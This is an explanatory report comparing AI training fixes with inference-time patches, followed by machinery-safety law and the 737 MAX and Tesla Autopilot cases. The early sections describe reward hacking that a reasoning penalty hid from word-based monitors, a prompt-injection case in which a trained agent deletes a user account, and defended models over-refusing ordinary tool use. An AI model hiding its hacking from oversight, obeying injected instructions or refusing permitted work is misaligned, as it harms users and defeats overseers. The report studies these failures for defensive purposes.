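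Filtering has a more basic weakness when the model can search. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when the model was both trained further and given the abstract. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, retrieved Wikipedia pages similarly undid refusals. Adding retrieval can therefore reverse a training fix without changing the model's weights.

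Filtering also seems to work for only some failures. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that filtering did not consistently help the models resist further training. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. If so, filtering will do little about hallucination, since a model's tendency to guess doesn't come from a small set of documents.

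### A penalty that changed the wording

Training can also suppress the signs of a failure without fixing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any product. The failure was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

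*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-associated features became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is a fall in vocabulary and is easily mistaken for a fall in hacking. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. A program that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was behaving worse.

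In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which may have had other causes.

The episode also shows how a training fix can make a patch less effective. Some checkers look for signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning, which depends on the model writing down what it is doing. If a developer trains the reasoning to look clean, such a checker becomes less useful, even if the checker itself stays the same.

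### Can safety training make a model less safe?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, claim that safety training can leave a model less safe than its base, the same model without that training. In their example, an agent (a model that uses software tools on a user's behalf) retrieves a text asking it to demonstrate an account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing" by removing user 7731. According to the paper, the base model refuses, while a model trained to resist such attacks deletes the account, and does so in 78% of attacks of this kind.

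The 78% comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). It tested three training fixes on open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The fixes are meant to protect against prompt injection, where an attacker hides hostile instructions in text that a model reads. StruQ trains the model to use markers to tell instructions from data. SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of it.

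On the study's 289 attacks, the base Llama-3-8B refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But Li and Zhao had chosen those attacks from a larger set, based on how the models had responded. They chose 160 because a base model had refused and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because they got past several defences.

The choice of test attacks can produce a large gap in scores between two equally safe models. Suppose each model refuses 80% of 500 attacks, and their failures are independent. The first model will refuse and the second comply on about 80 attacks, and the reverse will happen on about 80 others. A test made only of the first group would score the first model at 100% and the second at 0%.

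According to the study's appendix, the set shows what kinds of failure occur and should not be used to estimate overall performance. The later paper repeats the 78% figure without that warning. The figures also conflict. Attacks succeeded against the StruQ version 63% of the time overall, but the rates for the three categories of attack are 68%, 78% and 86%, and the overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every category.

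The study also includes a fairer comparison, on 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of the attacks, while the reported rate for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, is 79.6%. If both models faced the same 500 attacks, 58 more got past Meta SecAlign, too many to attribute to chance. This supports the claim that safety training can make a model less safe in some respect, but the drop is about 12 points, much smaller than the 45 to 56 points on the selected attacks.

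The fairer test also departs from how Meta meant developers to use Meta SecAlign, which is to put untrusted text, such as web pages and tool results, in a separate "input" role. When the researchers placed the attacks there, the refusal rate rose to 79.6%, level with the base. They object that developers would have to know in advance which text is hostile. That seems too strong, because a developer can put all the text from a web page in the input role without judging it. But the objection holds for attacks that users type themselves.

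The study's results on ordinary work are more convincing because they come from a standard set of 97 harmless tasks, such as finding a report in a folder. The researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results, but a model takes its first action before seeing any of them.

| Base model | Added training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
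| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

SecAlign made Mistral nearly useless as an agent. The model often refused to use tools its instructions had given it, and repeated the refusal each time the software prompted it to retry. The StruQ version of Llama also failed at the first step on most tasks, but it usually recovered and completed almost as many as the base model. Meta's version completed about as many tasks as the base Llama-3-8B, although the study has no result on these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B itself. The damage varied greatly with the model and how the developer trained it, so these results are a reason to test each training fix on ordinary tasks rather than to reject training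 in general.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* also argues that training is the wrong way to fix some failures. Whether an agent may delete an account depends on what the user has authorized, and that information is usually missing from the text the model reads. The paper therefore proposes an inference-time patch: a separate program that checks each action against a list of permissions before it runs. A developer could instead write the permissions into the prompt, so the claim that no training could work is too strong. But permissions differ between customers and change from day to day, so the model's weights can't hold the current list, while a program can look it up.

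### Patch against training fix

Few studies apply a patch and a training fix to the same model and the same failure. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other training methods, and Li and Zhao compare trained models with their base models. Jampani and colleagues discuss guard models, but their main comparisons are all between training methods.

The clearest direct comparison concerns missing knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) asked small open models multiple-choice questions about events after their training. They supplied the relevant articles through either retrieval or further training. Mistral-7B answered 48% of the questions correctly on its own and 88% with retrieval. Training on the articles raised its score to only 50%, or 59% when the researchers added many paraphrases of each passage. Combining retrieval and training gave 83%,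 slightly worse than retrieval alone.

For new facts, the patch was clearly better. The conditions favoured it, since the researchers had made the questions from articles in the collection, and the training used plain text without practice questions. The result also doesn't show which fix is better for refusing harmful requests or admitting ignorance, where the model needs a different habit rather than another fact.

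For those failures, a company that says its patch works as well as retraining will often have to run the comparison itself. It would need to test at least three versions of one model (unchanged, patched and retrained) on the same questions, including some that neither fix was designed for. Testing a fourth version with both fixes would show whether they catch different errors.

### How each kind of fix is lost

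A patch can disappear without any change to the model. For example, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, said in May 2025 that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The change bypassed the normal review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then published its prompts, added checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

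Patches are attractive because they take effect quickly, but that speed also made this failure possible, since one edit changed the answers to everyone who used the account. It also makes a lost patch easy to restore, if someone notices the loss. A company can guard against such losses with ordinary measures, such as requiring a second person to approve every change and automatically testing that the patch is running.

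A deployer can also leave a patch out, which is normal with downloadable models. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, it warned in the model card that developers might need to add safeguards to reproduce the protections built into OpenAI's services. Anyone could run the weights without those safeguards. OpenAI also warned that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that it could not then add further protections or withdraw access. For such a model, a safety claim that relies on the developer's checkers applies only to the developer's own service.

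Training fixes are part of the model's weights, but some, like inference-time patches, also depend on how the deployer sets up the model. Meta SecAlign relies on a separate input role for content such as web pages, and a developer who puts that content in the same role as user messages loses part of the protection. A safety claim based on such a fix has to cover both the training and the required setup.

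Further training is the main threat to training fixes. Customers can train a downloaded model as they like, and the Wikipedia experiment shows that training on harmless text can undo a safeguard. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders usually have less opportunity to train it, but the developer keeps training it, and an update meant to improve coding or tone can weaken an earlier safety fix.

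OpenAI described a failure of this kind in 2025. On April 25, after tests that had looked good, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The company concluded that several training changes had together caused this. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

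OpenAI first responded with a patch, editing the system prompt two days after the release to limit the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This training fix was quick only because an acceptable older version existed. If every version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to train and test a new one while relying on the edited prompt to limit the harm.

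If a developer finds a flaw in a training fix after a model has been downloaded, it can publish corrected weights but can't replace the copies people already have. Data filtering holds up best in downloaded models because it survives the further training that removes other safeguards. It is also the slowest fix to correct, because a developer who finds that the filter missed something may have to retrain the model from scratch.

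## Why do product safety rules put design before added protection?

European rules for machines and medical devices require makers to try first to design a danger out, then to protect people from whatever remains, and finally to tell them about the risk that is left. The reasons for this order apply partly to AI, but they don't simply favour training fixes over inference-time patches.

### The three steps in law

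The basic international standard for safe machine design is ISO 12100, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) is an identical national edition of its 2010 text. The standard calls any potential source of harm a hazard, and defines risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. A spinning blade is a hazard, while the risk is how likely it is to cut someone and how badly. The designer has to reduce risk in this sequence:

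1. Inherently safe design: the designer removes the hazard, or reduces the risk, by changing the machine itself.
2. Safeguarding: where that is "not practicable" or not enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices.
3. Information for use: the maker tells users about the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, and how to work safely with it.

The third step may not replace either of the others.

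European law makes the order binding. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, requires makers to apply three principles "in the order given", starting with "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". Under that wording, a maker could treat eliminating and reducing a risk as alternatives. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the directive in January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Its first principle is stricter, requiring makers to "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks".

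Medical device rules use the same order. Annex I, section 4, of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers first to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture". Protection measures come next, "including alarms if necessary", followed by safety information and, where appropriate, training.

Employers use a longer version called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety research institute NIOSH, lists five kinds of action in a "preferred order of action based on general effectiveness".

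| Step | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation | NIOSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate hazards, or minimise risks | Safe design and manufacture | Elimination, substitution |
| Protection | Protective measures | Protection measures, including alarms | Engineering controls |
| Information and behaviour | Information on residual risks, training | Safety information, training | Administrative controls, personal protective equipment |

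The last column fits only loosely, because engineering controls can include changes that ISO 12100 would count as design.

### One machine through all three steps

A hypothetical press seals plastic trays with a hot plate. An operator slides each tray under the plate, which comes down hard enough to crush a finger.

At the first step, the designer narrows the opening so that a tray fits through but a finger does not. ISO 12100 lists this method for crushing hazards, as well as limiting the force of the moving part. The narrow opening removes the crushing hazard during normal work. But the plate still has to be hot to seal the trays, and someone has to open the press to clean it.

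In the second step, the designer guards against the heat by putting a locked cover over the plate and connecting it to the controls, so that the press can't run with the cover open and the cover can't open until the plate has cooled. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to stop or not start if part of such an interlock fails or is missing.

At the third step, the manual warns cleaners that the frame stays warm after the cover unlocks, and tells them to disconnect the power and wear gloves.

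The cover can stop protecting people if its switch sticks, a mechanic leaves it off after a repair, or an operator who finds it slow tapes a magnet over the sensor. Under ISO 12100, designers are supposed to consider whether workers have a reason to bypass protection, for example because it slows production or is hard to use. In a 2006 report, Germany's federation of industrial accident insurers estimated from a survey that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time.

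None of these events would bring back the crushing hazard, because the narrow opening has no switch that can stick and nothing for the operator to bypass. ISO 12100 puts design first because measures inherent to the machine "are likely to remain effective", whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be violated. The hazard could still return if the factory changed the design, for example by widening the opening to take deeper trays.

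Warnings come last because they work only if people read, remember and follow them. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2015), a chart of the five levels, explains that the top three are more effective because they "control exposures without significant human interaction".

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz applied the same reasoning to chemical plants. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a lot of hot, flammable cyclohexane, partly because only a small share of it reacted on each pass through the process. The usual response to such accidents was to add alarms, valves and procedures. Kletz asked why the plant needed so much of the chemical, and titled a 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

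Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design. Engineers now usually describe it as four methods: keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions such as lower pressure, and simplify the plant so there are fewer ways to make a mistake. The word "safer" is accurate because a plant that stores one tonne of a toxic chemical instead of forty still has a hazard, but a smaller one.

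The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, became a standard example. Methyl isocyanate escaped from a storage tank and killed thousands of people. The plant had three systems that could have limited the release, but its operators had shut down the refrigeration, the flare was out of service, and the scrubber failed to contain the gas. Kletz observed that methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, not a raw material or the final product, and that storing it was convenient but not essential.

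Bhopal also shows why several layers of protection can add less safety than expected. Poor maintenance can disable all of them at once, which is an example of common-cause failure. Storing less of the chemical would have limited the harm no matter how badly the owners maintained the rest of the plant.

### Warnings and design in American courts

American product liability law has a related rule. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* summarizes principles that courts may adopt. Under comment l to section 2, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a maker can reasonably design out a risk, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

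The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule that year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic, Roberto Martinez, was hurt when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he fitted it to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of the danger. The court still upheld the finding that the tyre's design was defective, because there was evidence of a safer way to make the part of the tyre that grips the wheel.

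That evidence was essential because, under section 2(b), a design is defective only if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A kitchen knife is dangerous because it is sharp, but a blunt one would be useless, so the person suing has to show that the maker could have used a better design.

The American rule distinguishes design from warnings but not from guards. Courts commonly find a design defect when a machine lacks a guard it should have had, so adding a guard can itself be the safer design. An AI company could similarly argue that adding a checker is the safer design, but comment l would offer little support for replacing a checker with a notice that answers may be wrong.

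### Limits of the order

Each of these rules includes a condition that can excuse a maker from changing the design. Under the Machinery Regulation, makers must come as close as they can to its objectives, which the state of the art may make unattainable. The Medical Device Regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as doing so without worsening the device's balance of benefits and risks. The preamble to the European Union's companion law on diagnostic tests ties the same phrase to the state of the art in medicine.

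ISO 12100 counts the machine's cost as a factor but ranks it last, after safety, function and ease of use. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, may give cost more weight. The 2010 edition requires makers to eliminate hazards or reduce risks to "the lowest practicable level", while the draft requires only "a tolerable level". According to a note in the draft, a risk is usually tolerable once no further financially feasible measure would reduce it significantly.

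According to *Hierarchy of Controls*, an archived NIOSH page, removing a hazard may be inexpensive and simple while a process is still being designed, but tends to be difficult once the process is running. A company that waits until after launch to consider removing a hazard can therefore make added protection look like the only reasonable choice.

Changing a design can also move the risk elsewhere. The draft standard counts automatic feeding as inherently safe design because it keeps workers' hands away from the machine, but it also warns that feeding devices can create hazards when someone is correcting a fault, and may trap or crush people. On a larger scale, refrigerator makers replaced toxic or flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer.

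There is less evidence that putting design before added protection reduces injuries than the rule's legal standing suggests. ISO 12100 justifies the order by "experience", without giving injury figures alongside it. A fair test would compare similar products whose makers did and did not put design first. However, the hazards that makers remove are probably the ones that are easier to remove, which would distort the comparison.

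Part of the case for design holds without data, because a removed hazard can't hurt anyone. But the design step also covers changes that only reduce a risk, and a good guard may prevent more injuries than a weak design change. Suppose a type of saw would injure 100 people with no safety measures. A slower blade prevents 30 of those injuries. A guard prevents 95% of injuries where workers use it, but they bypass it on 37% of the saws. The guard alone leaves about 40 injuries, compared with 70 for the slower blade alone, and using both leaves about 28. The maker would still have to consider the slower blade first, but leaving out the guard would be a serious mistake.

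### What counts as design in a language model?

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, sorted engineers' safety measures into four categories and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning:

- Inherently safe design excludes the hazard, as when an airship uses a gas other than hydrogen. The counterpart is a model that people can interpret, or one that ignores information with no causal link to the outcome.
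- Safety reserves leave room for the unexpected, as when a beam can carry more than its planned load. The counterpart is training a model to do well in the worst plausible conditions instead of only on average.
- Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails, as an electrical fuse does. The counterpart is the "reject option", where an unsure model declines to answer and a person takes over.
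- Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings. The counterparts include software that guides its operators, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

The paper expresses a safety reserve as a quantity to keep small:

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

θ is the unknown conditions of use, R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest loss any model could achieve if the conditions were known. Suppose one chatbot makes 1 avoidable error per 100 answers in English and 9 in other languages, while a second makes 3 in English and 4 in other languages. If nine in ten questions are in English, the first is better on average, with 1.8 avoidable errors per 100 answers against 3.1. The second has the larger safety reserve because its worst result is 4, compared with 9 for the first.

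Varshney had loan decisions and medical diagnosis in mind, and the first category, inherently safe design, is hard to apply to a large language model. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) do not count interpreting and repairing an opaque model after training as inherently safe design, because the interpretation is not the rule the model actually uses. By that standard, neither retraining nor patching makes today's language models inherently safe. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged that inherently safe AI was far off, and it focused on safe failure and safety margins.

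A patch and a training fix can also belong to the same category. A model trained to answer "I don't know" and a checker that withholds doubtful answers are both examples of safe fail. Varshney warns that a model's apparent confidence means little where it had few training examples, and recommends that a person examine all such cases.

Design is a broader category in ISO 12100 and includes changes that reduce a risk without removing the hazard. But this category excludes guards, even those fitted at the factory. The standard defines a guard as a barrier "designed as part of the machine", and a design measure as one that works "without the use of guards or protective devices". By analogy, a checker that a company builds in from the start is added protection, because the model behind it still produces the harmful or false answers.

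Under the 2010 edition, a checker is closer to a protective device, a class that includes equipment that detects a person and triggers a stop, than to inherently safe design. A developer could object that the same edition discusses control systems under inherently safe design, and that a checker is part of how an AI product controls itself. The 2025 draft weakens that objection by moving control systems to the safeguarding chapter, with new text on software and AI. The revision was not final in mid-2026, when DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a German listing of a newer draft, invited public comments until September.

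The table applies ISO's distinction to measures for language models. The classifications are analogies, since the standard covers machinery.

| Measure | Kind of fix | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous text out of the training data | Training fix | Design | The model never learns the material |
| Training a model to refuse | Training fix | Between design and protection | Harmful answers become rarer, but the knowledge remains |
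| Taking away an agent's tool for deleting accounts | Patch | Design | The agent can no longer delete accounts with that tool |
| Greedy decoding instead of sampling | Patch | Design | It changes how the model operates, like slowing a blade |
| Checker on answers | Patch | Added protection | The model still makes the errors |
| Notice that answers may be wrong | Neither | Information | The user has to find the errors |

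Some inference-time patches are therefore design measures, and some training fixes resemble guards, so a company can't show that it put design first just by saying it retrained the model.

Classifying a measure as design does not show that it works. Contrastive decoding would count as design because it changes how a model operates, yet one version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), could increase hallucinations. ISO prefers design mainly because it is likely to last, but further training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking, which changes the model's weights.

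A checker can also be harder to remove than a machine guard. A factory worker can unscrew a guard, but a customer who uses a model through the developer's servers can't switch off the checker and has to find wording that gets past it.

Even where a checker is the right choice, the machinery rules suggest how a company should build it. The Machinery Regulation requires that guards be hard to bypass and create no new hazard, and that machines stop when an interlock fails. An AI product following the same principle would withhold answers whenever its checker was not running. ISO's warning about incentives also applies, because a researcher whose harmless biology questions are repeatedly blocked has a reason to disguise them or use a less protected model.

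For hallucination, no known change to training removes the hazard, so the three-step order allows a company to rely partly on retrieval and checkers. This permission can expire, because under ISO 12100 a design may become unjustifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk. For machinery this may take decades, but AI developers release new models every few months, so a company would have to keep checking whether its patch is still the best it can do. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems.

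## What happened when aircraft and car regulators accepted added protection?

Regulators often approve products whose makers left a hazard in place and added software to control it. Three such cases turned out differently. Software that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Tesla updated about two million cars to keep drivers attentive while its Autopilot system steers, and the US road safety regulator then opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a car from skidding, has saved thousands of lives. The Boeing and Tesla additions both relied on a person to step in, but the product made that person less likely to do so in time.

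### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than those on earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushed the nose up further. The control column therefore became easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose much of their lift. US certification rules don't allow that, because pilots can tell from a heavier pull that they are nearing a stall.

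Boeing left the engines where they were and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

The airframe's remaining hazard was fairly small, since airliners rarely fly that close to a stall. MCAS added a larger one, because it could push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that Boeing's analysis had rated MCAS below "hazardous", and that a single sensor was acceptable at that lower rating.

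MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first planned it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS moved the stabilizer again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilots had corrected the stabilizer.

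### What certification assumed about pilots

US guidance ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its consequences. A "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than about once in a billion and must not result from a single fault. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

That rating depended on how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, pull on the column to counter it, promptly re-trim the aircraft, and follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued.

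Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom instead of the several confusing ones that airline pilots would face at once.

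Boeing had some evidence of the danger. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Most airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had got approval to leave it out of their manual. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

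### Two crashes and a warning in between

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before the crew lost control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, responded with an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The directive was a warning, the weakest of the three steps in product safety rules, and it left MCAS unchanged. In December 2018 the FAA calculated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according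 to the House Transportation Committee. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. A single sensor had again given a false reading. The crew cut electric power to the stabilizer, as the instructions required, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel that moves it. Flight data suggest that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

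The NTSB said that the pilots' responses in both accidents did not match the assumptions behind the design. It left it to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators to decide whether the pilots had made mistakes. If trained crews respond differently from what a safety assessment used for certification assumes, the assessment is wrong whether or not the crews made mistakes.

### A second software fix

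The aircraft stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. When it returned, the engines were in the same place and it still had MCAS. Three of the seven safety issues that the FAA listed, in a summary quoted in a document from the Senate Commerce Committee, concerned MCAS alone, and Boeing dealt with all three mainly through software:

| Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on one sensor | Compares two sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much |
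| Could activate repeatedly | Activates once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Could move the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the column | Stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so the revised system does nothing when they conflict. That is safe only if the aircraft can fly without MCAS, which is why the European regulator, EASA, asked for test flights with MCAS switched off. The comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because of ice or a maintenance error. The limit on how far the stabilizer can move protects the aircraft even then, so it may be the more valuable change.

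Besides the changes to MCAS, the FAA required a working alert for sensor disagreement, new wiring for the stabilizer, revised emergency procedures, and a sensor test on each aircraft before it returned to service. Pilots had to complete new training on MCAS, as FlightGlobal reported. They are still part of the protection, but they no longer have to overcome a system that repeatedly counteracts their inputs.

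The evidence was also better. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), a panel from NASA, the Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA reviewed Boeing's changes, and none of its members had worked on the original certification. The FAA addressed all of the panel's return-to-service recommendations before it lifted the grounding in November 2020. Regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil joined the FAA in testing the new procedures with airline pilots of varying experience. These tests came much closer to the accident conditions than Boeing's original simulator tests.

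EASA reviewed the design itself and set its own terms in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). It allowed crews to turn off a false stall warning so that the shaking control column would not distract them. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of angle-of-attack data. In December 2022, the US Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have such a system by three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version.

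In the four years after the MAX returned, investigators traced no crash to the revised MCAS, so the case is poor evidence against added software as such. Boeing kept MCAS and made it safer by removing its dependence on one sensor, limiting its power and testing it with realistic faults, all of which it could have done before the first crash.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It can't handle every situation, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated whether Tesla did enough to make sure drivers did so.

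NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient or the crash was unrelated, for example when another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet surfaces. At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

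NHTSA blamed a mismatch between drivers' confidence in Autopilot and its weak checks on their attention. Drivers were confident because Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that people tend to stop concentrating once a car takes over the steering, and that a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. A camera that watches the driver's eyes would not detect this kind of distraction.

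In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars and sent them a software update. It had five parts:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers unsure whether Autosteer is on | An optional setting that switches off cruise control along with Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers looking away just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
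| Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot |
| Alerts too easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two of the models |

All five changes are meant to make the driver more attentive or better informed, and none makes Autopilot better at avoiding a crash by itself. Tesla could also have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but the recall only added stricter attention checks outside those conditions.

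### Did the update work?

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Two weeks later, its letter to Tesla gave several reasons to doubt that it had (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the kinds that had led to the recall. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer. NHTSA's test centre also compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was blocked, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The camera is one of the two main ways the car checks attention (the other is force on the steering wheel), so the test applies only when the camera can't see the driver.

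The remedy also included a setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer, but in cars already on the road it was off by default, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Meanwhile, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the recall's closer monitoring and released two other updates for related crashes without including them in the recall.

Twenty crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but judging whether it helped requires a crash rate. The rate would be one crash per 5 million miles if drivers covered 100 million miles on Autopilot in that period, and one per 50 million if they covered a billion. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and whether it had tested the changes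 with human participants. An auditor could ask the same questions of a company that adds a checker to a chatbot.

Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach so many cars. But this figure measures only how many cars received the update, not whether it had any effect.

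The effectiveness inquiry was still open in October 2025, when CBT News listed Autopilot among NHTSA's continuing Tesla investigations, and it does not appear to have closed since. Such delays are not unusual. NHTSA took more than four years to close a preliminary investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and did so in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

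Meanwhile, Electrek (2026) reported in January that new Teslas would come with cruise control only, and that buyers who wanted automatic steering would have to pay for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Any finding about Autopilot will therefore apply mainly to older cars.

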